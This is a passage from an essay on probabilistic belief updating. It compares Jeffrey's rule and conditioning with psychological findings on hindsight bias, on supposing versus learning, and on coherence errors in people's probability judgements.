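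Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their past perspective might. People may also be more prone to the bias in some roles than in others. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who observed in 2026 that scientists have simply assumed they show the bias about their own research predictions.

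Hindsight bias may also be a side effect of useful learning. In 2023 Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that when people learned the true populations of some countries, their memories of earlier estimates shifted, but they also made better estimates for new countries. If people replace an old opinion with a better one, the old one can be hard to recover. That is a problem for retrospective conditioning, which needs the old opinion, but not for a doctor who reassesses the eight outcomes from scratch.

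### Supposing something and learning it

The other experiment that Diaconis and Zabell cite bears on conditioning itself. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had participants read about the setup of a scientific experiment. Some then learned its first result and judged how likely further trials were to agree with it. Others made the same judgement for each possible first result. People who had learned a result thought it more likely to recur than did people who had only supposed it. Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment too, with 608 participants, and FORRT records an effect of d = 0.40.

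The people who supposed the result E were reporting P(A | E), and the people who had learned it were reporting P*(A). Conditioning requires these to be equal, but they differed, as Ramsey had warned they might.

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared learning that something is true with supposing it, first with 40 undergraduates and decks of cards. Across three experiments, learning changed people's probabilities more than supposing did. The participants had no reason to think that learning E would tell them anything beyond E, unlike the detective who read about a stabbing in the confession. So at least one of the two judgements seems to be wrong, although the difference alone doesn't show which.

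People could in principle find the conditional probability P(A | E) by estimating P(A and E) and P(E) and dividing. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed people brief scenes of simple shapes and asked them to estimate all three probabilities. The ratio of people's estimates of P(A and E) and P(E) predicted their direct estimate of P(A | E) poorly, and the direct estimate was more accurate. This counts in favour of introspection, because the J-condition has people judge conditional probabilities directly, and against retrospective conditioning, which requires the doctor to divide.

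### Tests of Jeffrey's rule

Jiaying Zhao and Daniel Osherson tested the J-condition, which they called "invariance", in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence* (2010). In their first experiment, participants gave probabilities for events in Jeffrey's example of the cloth seen by candlelight. Their second experiment used one story in which the J-condition seems justified and another in which it doesn't. People's judgements conformed roughly to Jeffrey's principle. A repetition of the second experiment with 330 people recruited online gave very similar results.

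This is the most encouraging evidence for introspective updating, but it covers only part of the task, because Zhao and Osherson chose the partitions themselves and each partition had only two members. The mistakes about the cloth and the crackling recording both came from a poor choice of partition.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Over were less encouraging in *Categorical induction from uncertain premises* (2014). They asked questions such as how likely robins are to have an ulnar artery if there is an 80 per cent chance that falcons have one. In some of their materials, half of all animal species had the left-handed version of a substance and half the right-handed version. Suppose someone thinks robins have the same version as falcons with probability 0.7, and falcons have the left-handed one with probability 0.8. Jeffrey's rule makes the probability that robins have the left-handed version

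0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The rule often came close to the average answer. But when Hadjichristidis and colleagues analysed how the answers varied, they concluded that people concentrate on the part of the sum with the highest probability. In this example that part is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, close enough to the full sum of 0.62 for an average to hide the difference. With a probability of 0.6 for falcons, the gap is wider, since the full sum is 0.54 and the larger part is 0.42. In experiments on explanation, people making predictions similarly ignored every explanation except the best one. Over and Hadjichristidis had already argued in a 2009 commentary, *Uncertain premises and Jeffrey's rule*, that Jeffrey's rule does not account for people's actual probability judgements.

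Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested both the rule of total probability and Jeffrey's rule. The rule of total probability requires P*(A) to equal the sum of P*(A | Ei) P*(Ei), with all the probabilities taken at the same moment. Someone who breaks this rule is incoherent, but someone who obeys it and breaks Jeffrey's rule has changed a conditional probability, as the radio listener did on hearing crackle, and may have been right to do so. Researchers who ask only for the old conditional probabilities can't tell an arithmetic error from a considered rejection of the J-condition.

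Ambiguous evidence can lead people into another error, which Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) call double updating. *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence* studies a problem in which an effect has two possible causes, one of which has produced it more often in the past. The solver has to work out which cause was responsible this time and then revise how prone each cause is to produce the effect. People who double update use the past record to decide which cause was responsible, then add the case to the record as settled.

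Suppose a listener has heard eight readings by Olivier and two by Gielgud, and then hears one too muffled to identify. Judging by the earlier readings, the reader is 80 per cent likely to be Olivier. If the listener counts this as a ninth reading by Olivier, Olivier's share rises to 9/11, or 82 per cent, though the muffled reading gave no information about who reads more often. Dividing it between the two in the ratio 8 to 2 correctly leaves his share at 80 per cent, as does Jeffrey's rule.

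### Reports that don't add up

Some errors appear even when the evidence is certain. In *Category-based updating*, Zhao and Osherson (2014) studied how people revise probabilities after one possibility is ruled out. Conditioning raises all the others in proportion, but people tended to keep their earlier probabilities for salient events. Suppose the four defendants are equally likely to be guilty, and the police then clear d, the right-handed man. The other three should now have probability 1/3 each, so the probability that the culprit is a woman rises to 2/3. Someone who keeps that probability at 1/2 gives the two women 1/4 each and b, the remaining man, 1/2.

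Judy Benjamin's map has the same structure. If the officer had ruled out the Red Second Company area in answer to her question, the probability of Blue should have risen to 2/3, but a person who sticks to "Blue or Red, fifty-fifty" would leave it at 1/2. Van Fraassen's audiences also answered 1/2 for odds of 3 to 1. That answer may be right, but its popularity is weak evidence for it, because people would probably also give it in some cases where it is wrong.

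Hardly any experiments have tested how hearing a conditional statement changes a person's beliefs, which is the question Judy's problem raises. More research has examined whether people's probabilities for conditionals fit with their other probabilities. If "if p then q" has a probability of 0.8 and p has 0.5, coherence requires the probability of q to lie between 0.4 and 0.9. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (2015) reports that Pfeifer and Kleiter found generally good coherence on inferences of this form, and much poorer coherence on three others, such as inferring that p is false because q is false. The 2015 paper's own study used conditionals about current affairs, and participants supplied the probabilities themselves, as an introspective updater must.

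People also make more serious errors of coherence. Robinson and Hastie in 1985, and Van Wallendael and Hastie a few years later, found that people who receive information about one hypothesis often revise its probability and leave the rest alone, so the total is no longer 1. A formula would at least correct this, although anyone who adds up their numbers can also correct it.

Reported probabilities carry information. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes a study in which 151 people watched beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box and reported after each draw how likely each box was. Their estimates moved towards the true box as they saw more beads, and faster when the boxes differed more. The paper is about base-rate neglect, though, which is the tendency to give too little weight to what one knew before the evidence.

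If the doctor who read a test result in poor light shows this tendency and neglects how rare positive results are, they will report only how the slip looked, and Pearl's rule is then safer than Jeffrey's.

### Errors in the inputs

These findings affect how far to trust the judgements that go into Jeffrey's rule. If people can't reliably report their new opinions, the case for preferring introspection to a formula is weaker. The findings don't refute the rule as a norm, because its proof doesn't depend on how people behave.

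On a partition, the formula needs the same inputs as introspective updating. Both detectives need the old table and the new probability of 80 per cent for a woman. If that figure should have been 70, both get 0.575 for poison instead of 0.63. The formula removes the need to judge whether the old conditional probabilities still hold, and making that judgement helps only if it introduces smaller errors than it corrects.

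For the radio listener who heard crackle, the formula made the recording 54 per cent likely to be old, and the listener's own judgements made it 86 per cent. If the listener had put all three judgements 10 points too low, which is about as much as Fischhoff's students were swayed, those judgements would have made the recording 74 per cent likely to be old. That is still much closer to 86 per cent than the formula's 54 per cent.

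If the recording had been clean, the old conditional probabilities would have been right, and so would the formula's answer of 0.54. A listener who re-estimated them and got both 10 points too high would have ended up at 0.64. Reassessment does harm when there is a good reason to think nothing has changed, such as the doctor's judgement that the order of the operations is irrelevant.

Hindsight makes it harder to know whether the J-condition holds, because checking it means comparing a conditional probability now with the same one before the news. A listener who has absorbed the crackle without noticing may feel that old recordings were always this likely, find no change, and accept the J-condition when it has failed. The participants in the Nixon study would have missed their own changes of mind in the same way if Fischhoff and Beyth had not kept their original answers. Someone who expects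 to update can likewise write down the relevant conditional probabilities before the evidence comes in, but nobody will have done so for unanticipated news.
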